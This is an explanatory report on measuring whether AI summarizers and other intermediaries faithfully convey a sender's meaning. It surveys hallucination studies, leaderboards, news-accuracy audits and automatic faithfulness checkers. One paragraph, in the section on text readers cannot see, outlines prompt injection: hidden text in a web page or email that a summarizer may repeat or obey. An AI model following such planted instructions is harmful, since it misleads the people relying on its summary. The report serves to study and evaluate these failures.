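# How to check that AI intermediaries pass on what the sender meant

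## What does it mean to pass on a message faithfully?

People increasingly communicate through AI systems that rewrite, condense, translate or redraw what they send. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) cites a usage study in which writing-related tasks, including editing, summarizing and translating, made up more than 40% of ChatGPT's work-related use between July 2024 and June 2025. An AI intermediary is a system that turns a source into a delivered version. The source is the message as the sender gave it, whether text, speech, picture or video, and the delivered version is what the receiver reads, hears or sees. Faithfulness is the agreement between the two. It is hard to check because an unfaithful version can look just as good as a faithful one.

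### The scanner that changed numbers

The problem is older than today's AI. David Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* describes how Kriesel, a German computer science student, scanned a construction plan on a Xerox office machine in July 2013. Each room on the plan had a boxed label giving its floor area. In the scan, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres, and the much larger room next to it as 14. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* reports that one label changed from 21.11 on the plan to 14.13 in the copy. The wrong digits were sharp and neatly laid out. One machine made the same errors every time, while a second model made different ones on each of three runs. In a cost table scanned some weeks earlier, a 65 had become an 85.

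The cause was a compression method. The software cut the page into small patches, grouped the ones that looked alike, and used a single stored patch in place of every patch in a group. When it grouped a small 6 with the 8s, it replaced the 6 with a clean 8. A lossless variant also stores the difference between each original patch and its replacement, which is enough to restore the 6. Kriesel inferred that Xerox's machines skipped that step.

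Xerox mentioned character substitution twice in some 300 pages of manuals and again in a settings-panel notice, but the scanned files didn't include these warnings. In a question-and-answer sheet dated 13 August, Xerox (2013) still called substitution "unlikely" at the factory settings. A day later, The Register (2013) quoted a statement in which the company conceded that neither the default nor the highest-quality setting fully prevented it. By then, the bug was eight years old and present in hundreds of thousands of machines.

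A false 8 of this sort is a silent deviation, a change from the source's meaning that a reader can't detect from the delivered version alone. Ordinary compression damage visibly smears digits, so readers know not to trust them. Hofer and Böhme (2024) draw this contrast in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* for newer picture codecs, whose decoders generate plausible detail that was never transmitted.

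An attentive reader could notice the errors that Kriesel caught because the drawing of the room contradicted its label and the wrong figure broke the ascending order of the cost table. A wrong number that nothing nearby contradicted would have gone unnoticed, and nobody knows how many did. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, notes that research on misunderstanding in general has the same bias, with the strongest evidence for cases that somebody corrected and the weakest for those that nobody noticed. Any count based on complaints is therefore likely to be too low.

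### Signal, content and intention

Suppose Ana writes to her brother: "The roofer comes on Friday and wants £400. Don't pay him until the leak has stopped."

An intermediary can preserve the signal, meaning the exact characters (or, for a picture, the exact pixels). It can also preserve the stated content, as a good Spanish translation would while replacing nearly every character. A third thing it can preserve is the intended meaning, which is what Ana wanted her brother to understand, and her text may express that badly. Perhaps the house has two leaks and she means the one in the kitchen. Her brother receives her exact words, finds the attic dry, and pays. Being faithful to the source usually means being faithful to the intention too, but here the two conflict. An intermediary with information about the kitchen leak could have prevented the mistake only by writing something Ana had not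 written.

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding work of communication theory, sets meaning aside: "These semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." For the engineer, a message is one of a set of possible messages, and the system has to work for whichever one the sender selects.

Shannon did have a theory of fidelity, though, and it is more accommodating than that sentence suggests. Reproducing a continuous signal such as speech exactly would take a channel of infinite capacity, so the theory asks for reproduction within a tolerance. The user picks a function ρ(x, y) that measures how undesirable it is to receive y when the sender transmitted x. The fidelity of the system is the average of that function over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs:

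v = ∬ P(x, y) ρ(x, y) dx dy

The fidelity function can be the squared difference between two waveforms or the share of words that a listener gets wrong. For any chosen level of fidelity v, the source has a minimum rate R, in bits per second, at which it generates information. Shannon proved that a channel of capacity C can deliver fidelity arbitrarily close to v if R is no greater than C, but cannot if R is greater.

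This guarantee holds for whichever ρ the user picks, but nobody has a formula for ρ when the thing to preserve is meaning. Shannon could not write one down even for the intelligibility of speech, though he suggested that experiments might determine it in principle. The second gap matters more here, because x is the message that entered the system and the formula does not include what the sender had in mind.

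The mathematician Warren Weaver (1949) distinguished three levels of communication problem in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the best-known commentary on Shannon's theory. The technical problem is how accurately the symbols arrive, the semantic problem is how precisely they convey the desired meaning, and the effectiveness problem is whether the received meaning leads to the desired conduct. Weaver also proposed adding two boxes to Shannon's diagram of a communication system. The first is a source of "semantic noise" between the person and the transmitter, which distorts meaning in ways the person did not intend. The second is a "semantic receiver", which decodes the message a second time before it reaches its destination. An AI writing assistant now sits about where Weaver drew the first box, and a summarizer on the receiver's phone about where he drew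 the second, but Weaver gave no way to measure what happens inside either.

Someone still has to decide how large a difference counts. Abbaschian writes M for the intended meaning and M̂ for the one the listener reconstructs, and says a misunderstanding occurs when the distance d(M, M̂) reaches a threshold τ. A difference reaches the threshold if it would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion than the speaker sought. Hofer and Böhme use a simpler test for pictures, asking whether a human observer would describe the relevant detail differently. Their test is easier to run because it doesn't require guessing what anyone will do next, but it also picks up changes that would never matter. Neither test gives direct access to M, and Abbaschian accepts only observable evidence of intention, such as a later correction, a clarification or what the speaker goes on to do.

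### Adding, altering, leaving out

An intermediary can go wrong with Ana's message in three ways. It can add something, as in "The roofer comes on Friday and wants £400 in cash. Don't pay him until the leak has stopped." Ana said nothing about cash. It can change something, as in "The roofer comes on Friday and we owe him £400. Don't pay him until the leak has stopped." The day and the sum are the same, but the roofer's demand has become a debt that Ana admits. Or it can leave something out, as in "The roofer comes on Friday and wants £400." This is all correct, but without the instruction to wait, her brother will probably pay.

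Summarization researchers call the first two hallucination, which is content in the delivered version that the source does not support or that contradicts it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) call a hallucination extrinsic when it adds material absent from the document, like the cash, and intrinsic when it misrepresents material that is there, like the debt. Neither term covers omission. A checker that tests whether Ana's text supports each sentence of the shortened message will miss the omission.

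Human intermediaries have long worked under rules against all three. The US Courts' *Standards for Performance and Professional Responsibility for Contract Court Interpreters* require a rendering "without altering, omitting, or adding anything", and require interpreters to correct any of their own errors they discover during the proceeding. The professional association of court interpreters, NAJIT (2016), says that modern standards forbid summary interpreting in legal settings in almost all instances. An AI summarizer couldn't follow that rule, because summarizing requires leaving things out. For summaries, then, omission needs to be defined more narrowly, as leaving out content whose absence changes what the receiver will understand. Under this definition, a summary can leave out a remark about the weather but not the instruction not to pay. This rule is harder to enforce than the court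 rule because people can disagree about what mattered.

Whether a version is faithful doesn't depend on whether the source is true. If the roofer's message says £400 but the roofer wants £450, a faithful version still says £400. Silently changing it to £450 would make the version correct but unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues call correct information that the source doesn't support a factual hallucination. In their example, a model summarizing a news article about a London mayoral election added the year, 2016, which was correct but not in the article. The journalist's own summary also included it. They argued that such additions are acceptable when they make a better summary and agree with the facts.

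That seems reasonable for news, but less so for messages between people, where the receiver often needs to know what the sender said, mistakes included. If Ana's brother reads £450, he can't tell that she has the wrong figure in mind, and they may later quarrel about it. An intermediary that spots the error can flag it and leave her sentence unchanged.

### Who can see what

Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020) named the general phenomenon in *AI-Mediated Communication*, defining it as communication between people in which a computational agent operates on a communicator's behalf "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to accomplish communication goals. The definition excludes conversations with an assistant such as Siri, which represents nobody, and systems that only rank or filter what people see. A codec that redraws a speaker's face is a borderline case, since it modifies the message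 more to save bandwidth than to serve the speaker's goals.

Hancock and colleagues sort systems by several dimensions, including how much the system changes, how far it acts without supervision, and whether it works for the sender or the receiver. The last two largely determine who can notice when a message departs from what the sender meant. A sender who picks one of three suggested replies in Gmail reads the delivered version before it goes out, but a sender doesn't see that version when an agent answers on its own or the receiver's phone summarizes the message. Hancock and colleagues also observed that the AI's involvement commonly goes undisclosed, so the receiver may have no reason to wonder whether the message was changed.

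The usual distribution of knowledge looks like this, with "platform" standing for whoever runs the intermediary:

| | Intended meaning | Source | Delivered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | knows it | has it | seldom sees it |
| Receiver | has to infer it | usually lacks it | has it |
| Platform | does not know it | holds it | holds it |

No row is complete, and every check has to fill one of the gaps. One check shows the sender the delivered version, or a translation of it back into the sender's language. Another gives the receiver the source. A third has the platform compare the two texts it holds, which can be done automatically and with little effort but tests only faithfulness to the source. If Ana meant the kitchen leak, comparing the texts won't show it, so somebody has to ask her. Network engineers face a related difficulty. Their end-to-end argument is that only the two ends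 can check some things completely.

Real products do not always fit the table. WhatsApp can summarize a user's unread messages, and WhatsApp's *Catch up on conversations with Private Message Summaries* (2025) says that neither Meta nor WhatsApp sees the messages or the summary. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes the sealed computing environment meant to ensure this. This privacy rules out any check in which company staff read messages. The senders don't know there is anything to check, because they cannot see that anyone summarized their messages. Only the receiver has both texts, and the receiver asked for a summary to put off or skip reading the originals.

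Asking the receiver whether they understood the message does not help much either. Weaver pointed out that someone who answers "Certainly, I do" may have misunderstood the question. Ana learns more if her brother tells her in his own words what he is going to do on Friday. In ordinary conversation, people repair misunderstandings about once every 1.4 minutes, according to a figure Abbaschian cites. But Abbaschian argues that an AI intermediary cannot notice its own misreading and has no social reason to hesitate.

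A model can catch some of its own drift from the sender's meaning if it is told to check. Liu and colleagues tested whether an opinion survives two AI steps, in which a model writes an argument for an assigned stance and a second call to the same model infers the stance from the text. The experimenters assigned one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", so they knew the intended meaning, which a platform normally doesn't. Across 112 debate topics, none of nine models preserved the stance more than 70% of the time by default, where guessing would score 20%. GPT-5.4 preserved it 59% of the time. That rose to 77.5% when the experimenters raised its reasoning effort and prompted it to compare its work with the stance or text it was given and revise if they disagreed. The measure is strict because it counts "agree" turning into "agree strongly" as a failure, and whether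 that change is material depends on what the receiver does with the message.

### Catches and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a check works, whether a program or a person carries it out. The detection rate is the share of bad messages that the check flags. The false alarm rate is the share of good messages that it flags by mistake. Neither means much alone, since a check that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

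Suppose 1,000 messages pass through an intermediary and 50 come out with a changed meaning. A check flags 40 of those 50, a detection rate of 80%, and also flags 95 of the 950 faithful messages, a false alarm rate of 10%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unfaithful messages flagged (80%) and the share of faithful ones passed (90%), which is 85% here. Plain accuracy would mislead, because a check that passes every message would be right 95% of the time while catching none of the unfaithful ones. That check's balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

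Balanced accuracy also doesn't show what share of warnings are false. Of the 135 messages flagged in this example, only 40 are bad, so about seven in ten warnings are baseless, and users may stop following them up. This share rises as deviations become rarer, even if the check itself stays the same.

Calculating any of these rates also requires already knowing which 50 messages are bad. People can identify them by comparing each source message with the delivered version, but they may miss some errors. Researchers can instead plant the errors themselves, but then the detection rate covers only the kinds of error they thought to plant.

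## How often do AI summaries change what the source said?

In December 2024, the week Apple launched its AI features in the UK, an iPhone condensed several BBC alerts into one notification under the BBC's name, which included the line "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the healthcare insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The notification summarized the other two stories, about Syria and South Korea, correctly.

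BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* describes the broadcaster's complaint, on which Apple declined to comment, and an earlier case from 21 November. A screenshot from that case showed a grouped notification from the New York Times containing the words "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. An icon marked such notifications as grouped but did not show which part was wrong. In a blog note with the same title, the software developer Simon Willison understood the summaries to come from a model of about three billion parameters running on the phone, which is small by the standards of the time.

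Apple suspended its AI summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025 but kept them for other apps, including messaging. Later that year, with iOS 26, it brought news summaries back as an option, with a warning that summarizing can change a headline's meaning. Because the warning applies equally to every summary, it doesn't help readers tell which ones are false.

These cases don't give an error rate. At the time of the complaint, Apple had not disclosed how many summaries users had reported, and without a total, two bad notifications could be two in a thousand or two in ten million. As with the Xerox scanner, the known errors are the ones somebody was in a position to catch. A BBC journalist can recognize a false summary of a BBC story, but someone whose phone garbles a cousin's message may never open the original. Error rates have to come from studies in which someone collected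 the sources, generated the summaries and checked all of them.

### Twisted facts and added facts

The results of those studies depend heavily on what they count as an error. Maynez and colleagues would call "Netanyahu arrested" an intrinsic hallucination, which misrepresents what the source contains. The Mangione line is probably another, since the stories behind it did involve a shooting and a suspect.

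Extrinsic hallucinations, which add material that isn't in the source, can be harmless. In one example from Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, a short news item said police had found "plants" in "an elaborate grow house", and DeepSeek-R1's summary called it a cannabis grow house. The item never mentions cannabis, but few readers would object. In another case, the source named the hosts of a television programme called *Weekly Idol*, and the model added, correctly, that the programme was South Korean.

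An intrinsic error is nearly always harmful if the detail matters. Extrinsic additions range from helpful background to invention, and telling true additions from invented ones takes knowledge that is not in the source. A study that counts all additions as errors will report a much higher rate than one that counts only the false ones.

### Vectara's leaderboard

The most widely cited rates come from Vectara, a company that builds systems for answering questions from a customer's documents. Vectara also sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, so it gains when customers see hallucination as a serious problem. It scores its leaderboard with its own detector.

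Vectara's original *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) gave each model 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, and asked for a concise summary of each based only on the text. Vectara used its detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), to measure how often the source didn't support the summary. It computed the rates on 831 documents, leaving out 169 that at least one model refused to summarize. By April 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of unsupported summaries, at 0.7%. The rate was 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 4.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nearly 30% for the worst model on the list.

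These documents were very short, with a median of about 217 words and a quarter at 42 or fewer, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), which several Vectara researchers co-wrote. The *Weekly Idol* article is 13 words long. Summaries were typically 60 to 100 words, so the models were often closer to paraphrasing than condensing. The top models' scores had also become very close. On 831 documents, 0.7% is about six bad summaries and 0.8% is about seven, which is too small a difference to rank models by.

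In November 2025 Vectara replaced the test with one that uses more than 7,700 articles, up to 32,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The articles come from fields including law, medicine, finance, sport and technology. Slightly over half are what Vectara calls high-complexity texts, such as a page from a chip manual explaining which pins determine the boot order. The new prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge and caps the summary at 20% of the original's length. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything under 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Vectara keeps the articles secret so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

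Rates rose sharply. The lowest at launch was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that month, had 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Their makers have since replaced these models, so the launch figures are a baseline for late 2025 and don't measure today's models. Vectara has kept testing new models, and DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's guide to the board, records an update in May 2026.

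Neither leaderboard penalizes refusals, so a model could lower its rate by declining to summarize hard articles. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles each model summarized, and its launch ranking included only models that answered at least 95% of the time. There is no similar safeguard against omission, so a model that copied out only the first sentence of every article would do very well.

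### Why longer and harder documents raise the rate

Part of the increase is arithmetic. Both boards count whole summaries, so one bad sentence can be enough to fail a summary that is otherwise correct. Suppose that each sentence has a probability p of containing an error, independently of the others. A summary of n sentences then contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, a three-sentence summary goes wrong about 3% of the time and a twelve-sentence summary about 11% of the time, though the model is equally careful in both. Longer articles permit longer summaries, and some increase would follow from that alone. (Real errors cluster in difficult passages, so the formula is only a rough guide.)

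Vectara found higher rates on complex articles than on simple ones, and rates generally rose with article length. A summary of the boot-order page, for example, has to match each pin setting to its mode, and swapping two of them produces a fluent sentence that is wrong. But between the leaderboards, Vectara changed the articles, rewrote the prompt and moved to a newer version of its detector, so the gap between 0.7% and 3.3% can't be attributed to the articles alone.

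Where a fact sits in a long document also affects how faithfully a summary reports it. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and other models summarize sets of news stories and scientific papers divided into sections. For each summary sentence, they used an automatic checker called MiniCheck to find the document or section that best supported it and recorded how strong that support was. This separates faithfulness from coverage, so that a section the summary barely mentions doesn't look misreported.

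On several of the datasets, summaries were more faithful to the beginning and end of the input than to the middle. On others, they were more faithful only to the beginning. Wan and colleagues also reordered the documents and found that the models were less faithful when the important ones were in the middle. Adding documents made summaries less faithful up to a point, after which faithfulness recovered somewhat because the models concentrated on the end of the input.

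The remedies they tried were disappointing. Telling the model to attend to a particular part helped moderately with that part, but summarizing in pieces and merging the results made faithfulness worse. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones generally handle long inputs better, so the dip may be shallower now. It still suggests where to look first when checking a summary of a long thread or contract.

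Tests of summarizing several documents at once have found much higher error rates. *From Single to Multi* tested five models on news and conversations, asking them to summarize what the documents said about a given topic. On average, up to 75% of the content was hallucinated, with more of it towards the end of the summary. When the documents contained nothing on the requested topic, GPT-4o still wrote a summary 44% of the time and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo 79% of the time. A manual review of more than 700 of the extracted points traced most of the errors to models ignoring instructions or writing points too generic to be useful, which is a different failure from reporting an arrest that never happened.

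### Do reasoning models do worse?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and one might expect them to be more careful. On Vectara's old board they often did worse than their ordinary counterparts:

| Ordinary model | Rate | Reasoning model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | o1 | 2.4% |
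| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | the same, with thinking on | 4.5% |

Two of the gaps are large, and the other three are under one percentage point. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model run at its high setting, had one of the best scores on the leaderboard, at 0.8%.

Vectara tested whether the reasoning itself was the cause by pasting the reasoning R1 had written for each article into V3's prompt. If the reasoning were the cause, V3 should have got worse. Instead, its rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%, and simply telling V3 to think step by step lowered it to 1.5%.

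Vectara's alternative explanation is that R1 "overhelps" by adding true background that nobody asked for. Five annotators reviewed 50 articles on which HHEM had passed one model's summary and failed the other's. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's, but judged 33 of R1's to be benign, like the cannabis example, and 7 of V3's. That leaves 13 harmful cases for R1 and 12 for V3. These counts don't carry over to the full test because Vectara chose articles on which the two models differed, but in this sample nearly all of R1's apparent disadvantage came from benign additions.

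How a developer trained a model seems to matter more than whether it reasons, so "reasoning causes hallucination" is too strong. In the stance experiment by Liu and colleagues, extra reasoning combined with an instruction to check the result improved fidelity. But the pattern reappeared on the new leaderboard, where several prominent reasoning models had hallucination rates above 10%. It is unclear whether those hallucinations are also mostly harmless additions, because the published rate doesn't count them separately.

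### Answers to news questions

Vectara's figures come from one automatic judge. The largest study with human judges is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025 by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Media organizations in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity common news questions in 14 languages. One question, according to the German broadcaster DW, was "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" Journalists then rated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

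The EBU (2025) found at least one significant issue in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news. The figure was 81% with minor problems included, according to The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. News coverage mostly led with the 45%, but that figure is a poor measure of how often AI changes a text, because an answer can get every fact right and still be counted if it lacks a proper link. The most common serious problem, in 31% of answers, was missing, misleading or wrong attribution. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

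The figure for major accuracy problems, 20%, is a closer measure of how often AI changes what a source said, but it includes outdated information. An assistant that answers a question about this week by accurately reporting last year's article has made a mistake, but it hasn't distorted the article. A more basic limitation is that the assistants were answering questions. They had to find, choose and combine sources, and could make an error at any stage, whereas a summarizer given a single text doesn't have to find or choose sources.

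An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, came closer to measuring faithfulness. Almost one in five answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors. More than half of all answers had significant issues, and the EBU describes the later results as somewhat better but still poor. The judges in both studies worked for news organizations, which have a stake in how AI companies use their work, but they are also unusually well placed to notice when an answer garbles a story.

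### From "in this trial" to "in general"

A summary can also be wrong even when every noun and number in it is right. Suppose a medical paper reports that a treatment was effective in the patients studied, and a summary says that the treatment is effective. Changing the tense and dropping the qualification turns a result about some patients into a claim about everyone, which in this report's terms is a hallucination produced by an omission.

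In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They counted a summary as overgeneralized when its conclusions were broader than the original's. Most of the models overgeneralized even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

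The study also compared the models with human writers, which most work in this area doesn't do. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean the models overgeneralized five times as often. The interval is wide, but even its lower end is a big difference.

Scientific abstracts are a demanding test because researchers hedge on purpose. People hedge in ordinary messages too. "I can probably make Thursday" and "I can make Thursday" lead to different plans, but dropping "probably" is an easy way for a summarizer to save words.

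### Text that the reader cannot see

The errors so far are accidents, but people can also cause them deliberately. A web page, document or email may contain text that readers won't notice because it matches the background or the formatting hides it, but that software still passes to the model. The hidden text might be a false statement, which the summary repeats, or an instruction about what to say, which the model may follow. Researchers call hiding such instructions prompt injection. Willison wrote in March 2025 that prompt injection was no less of an open problem for personal digital assistants than in 2023. Hidden text also complicates any definition of faithfulness. If the source is everything in the file, a summary that repeats a hidden falsehood is faithful to the source but misrepresents what a human reader would have seen. An intermediary can reduce the risk by summarizing only the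 text visible on the screen, and a checker needs to compare the summary with that same text.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

The error rate for the grow-house summary depends on the study's design. If the summary contains five separate facts, one of them the added word "cannabis", a study that counts individual facts would record one error in five, or 20%. Under Vectara's rules, the whole summary counts as hallucinated, so the rate is 100%. The rate would be 0% with a judge who excuses true background, and also under Peters and Chin-Yee's method, because the summary makes no generalizations.

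The measured error rate also depends on what the detector counts as an error. When Vectara asked a general-purpose model, with a plain prompt, whether the R1 summaries in its sample contained hallucinations, the model agreed with the human annotators on 14% of them, because it didn't flag the benign additions. HHEM agreed on 88%.

The clearest example comes from Tamber and colleagues, who ran a second leaderboard alongside Vectara's, with harder material and an LLM judge that sees examples of errors marked by people. GPT-4o's error rate was 1.5% on Vectara's leaderboard and about 16% on the second one. Both figures are valid, because the leaderboards measure different things and tested closely related versions of the model. But a buyer's impression of the product would depend heavily on which figure they saw.

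Nearly all the text in these studies was also written for publication, by journalists, scientists or technical writers who state their facts in full. Private messages are short, rely on what both people already know and often leave the important part implicit. Apple's summarizer handles a vast number of these messages, but no one has published how often it gets them wrong.

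## How do automatic faithfulness checks work, and what do they miss?

A platform has both the source and the delivered version, so it can compare them using a faithfulness metric, a program that scores how well the first supports the second. Researchers have built such metrics on several principles.

Suppose a clinic writes to Ana, "The clinic moved the scan from Tuesday to Thursday because the doctor is away." Her phone shortens this to "The clinic moved the scan to Tuesday because the doctor is away." The summary reads well, and if Ana trusts it she will arrive two days early.

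### From counting words to asking a model

The oldest metrics count shared words. All twelve words of the false summary occur in the clinic's message. ROUGE-L, a common version, measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. Here that sequence includes eleven of the summary's twelve words. A correct rewrite, "They rescheduled it for Thursday, as the doctor is off", shares only four of its ten words with the message. The false summary therefore scores much higher on word overlap than the correct rewrite.

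Newer similarity metrics compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to represent what a text is about, but they can also score a false text above a faithful one. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested this with sets of three texts: an original, a rewrite that kept the facts, and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as beryllium in place of magnesium. In 99.58% of 8,327 sets, a small embedding model placed the false near-copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite was. The rewrites averaged about five times the original's length, which lowered their similarity scores, so the figure probably overstates the problem for rewrites of normal length. Even after training on such examples, the model placed the faithful rewrite closer only 29% of the time.

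An entailment model takes two texts and estimates how likely it is that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Given the clinic's message and the false summary, a good model gives contradiction the highest probability. Entailment models learn from short pairs of texts, so SummaC, from 2022, scores every source sentence against every summary sentence. In its simplest form, it keeps the best score for each summary sentence and averages them, which can hide a single false sentence in a long summary. SummaC may also reject a correct summary when the evidence spans two sentences. If the clinic writes "The scan was on Tuesday. We have moved it two days later," neither sentence alone implies that the scan is on Thursday. AlignScore, from 2023, helps in such cases by comparing the summary with longer chunks of the source.

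Metrics based on question answering, such as QAFactEval, take a phrase from the summary, here "Tuesday", and generate a question it answers, such as "When is the scan now?" A second model answers the same question using only the source. It finds "Thursday", and the mismatch lowers the score. The result depends on how the question is worded. If the program had asked "When was the scan?", the second model would also have answered "Tuesday", and the metric would have missed the error.

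Claim splitting breaks the summary into its smallest facts and checks each one. The false summary contains three: the clinic moved the scan, the new day is Tuesday, and the reason is the doctor's absence. FActScore, built to check biographies against Wikipedia, calculates the share of supported facts, which would be two out of three here. It also shows which fact is wrong. MiniCheck, which Wan and colleagues used, checks whether a document supports a claim. It was trained partly on errors that GPT-4 wrote for the purpose, but it can fail at simple inferences. In an example from *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026), the document gives water's boiling point as 212F, and MiniCheck rejects the claim that water boils at 100C.

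Splitting a summary into claims doesn't always help. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, it raised a small MiniCheck model's average balanced accuracy from 62.5% to 68.8%, but lowered a twenty-times-larger version's from 73.5% to 71.2%. A larger model can apparently handle the whole summary, and a claim taken out of its sentence may lose the context needed to check it.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade another system's output. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt, which gives the judge the article and the summary, defines hallucination as information that the article doesn't support, and asks for a reason and the exact unsupported words, or "none". For example, if the summary says "Tuesday" and the article doesn't support that, the judge should return "Tuesday".

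Judge models that give scores can be lenient about wrong dates and numbers. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) planted errors in news summaries and traced how two small judge models arrived at a rating from 1 to 5. One of them, Themis, typically gave a 2 for a wrong name or a reversed meaning but a 3 for a wrong number or date, the same as for a spelling mistake. The study covers only summaries whose rating changed after the errors were added, so it can't show how many errors the judges ignored.

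Apart from the similarity scores, all these methods start from what is in the summary, so omissions need a test of their own.

### A test made of hard cases

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of these detectors on summaries by modern language models. It has 75 articles from Vectara's old leaderboard, each with summaries by ten models. Human annotators marked the passages that the article did not support and sorted them into three groups. "Unwanted" covers contradictions and inventions, "benign" covers additions that are true but not in the article, like the cannabis in the grow-house story, and "questionable" covers passages that the annotators couldn't clearly classify. Most detectors scored close to 50%, no better than guessing.

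That result sounds worse than it is, because Bao and colleagues chose articles whose summaries existing detectors had disagreed about. Suppose two detectors are each right on 90 of 100 summaries and make their mistakes independently. They would both be right on 81 summaries, disagree on 18, and both be wrong on one. Exactly one detector is right whenever they disagree, so if a test used only those 18 summaries, their average accuracy would be 50%, no better than guessing.

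FaithBench's selection is less extreme, since its builders used several detectors and kept all ten summaries of each chosen article, including those on which the detectors agreed. But it still lowers scores, most of all for the detectors used to choose the articles. Bao and colleagues caution in *FaithBench* that their rankings don't hold for summaries in general.

Because FaithBench starts from summaries on which detectors disagree, it is harder than ordinary use, but it also tends to leave out the 1 in 100 summaries that fooled both detectors. Automatic checks are least likely to catch these errors in practice, so FaithBench may miss some of the worst cases in ordinary use.

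### Scores in 2025 and since

Tamber and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FaithBench, compared detectors on that test and three other human-labelled datasets. They left out FaithBench's benign and questionable summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy when the detectors judged whole summaries:

| Detector | Average of four datasets | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large) | 58.3% | 50.3% |
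| HHEM, Vectara's detector | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 77.4% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini as judge | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| o3-mini with FaithJudge | not tested | 84.0% |

The two judges in the middle of the table were zero-shot, meaning their prompts contained no worked examples. Every zero-shot method averaged below 78%. HHEM and GPT-4o helped select the FaithBench articles, which probably lowered their scores in the last column.

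FaithJudge is the method behind Tamber and colleagues' second leaderboard. For each summary being checked, the judge's prompt includes the other nine summaries of the same article, with the errors that people marked in them. With these examples, o3-mini flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones. It caught more hallucinations when given more annotated examples. This works for a leaderboard that reuses the same articles, but when Ana's phone summarizes the clinic's message, there will be no annotated summaries of that message to include in the prompt.

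Newer judges have not clearly moved beyond this range. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three judges 1,100 claims along with their source documents. Balanced accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 79.5%, even though one judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a list price at least ten times that of the cheapest. Stronger models now exist, so a judge today could do at least this well.

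*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) found that GPT-5-mini with reasoning did best at picking out the bad sentences in FaithBench, with an F1 score of 0.49, against 0.38 for MiniCheck and 0.35 for AlignScore. F1 combines the share of bad sentences found and the share of flags that are right. A detector that finds half the bad sentences, and whose flags are right half the time, scores 0.5. These scores can't be compared with the percentages in the table, but they show that FaithBench was still difficult in October 2026.

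Automatic checkers do better on older summaries. Atasoy and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of summaries from before the chatbot era, and the models' plain accuracy was 86% to 89%. But only 18% of the summaries in the larger set contained a hallucination, so a program that passed every summary in that set would have scored 82%.

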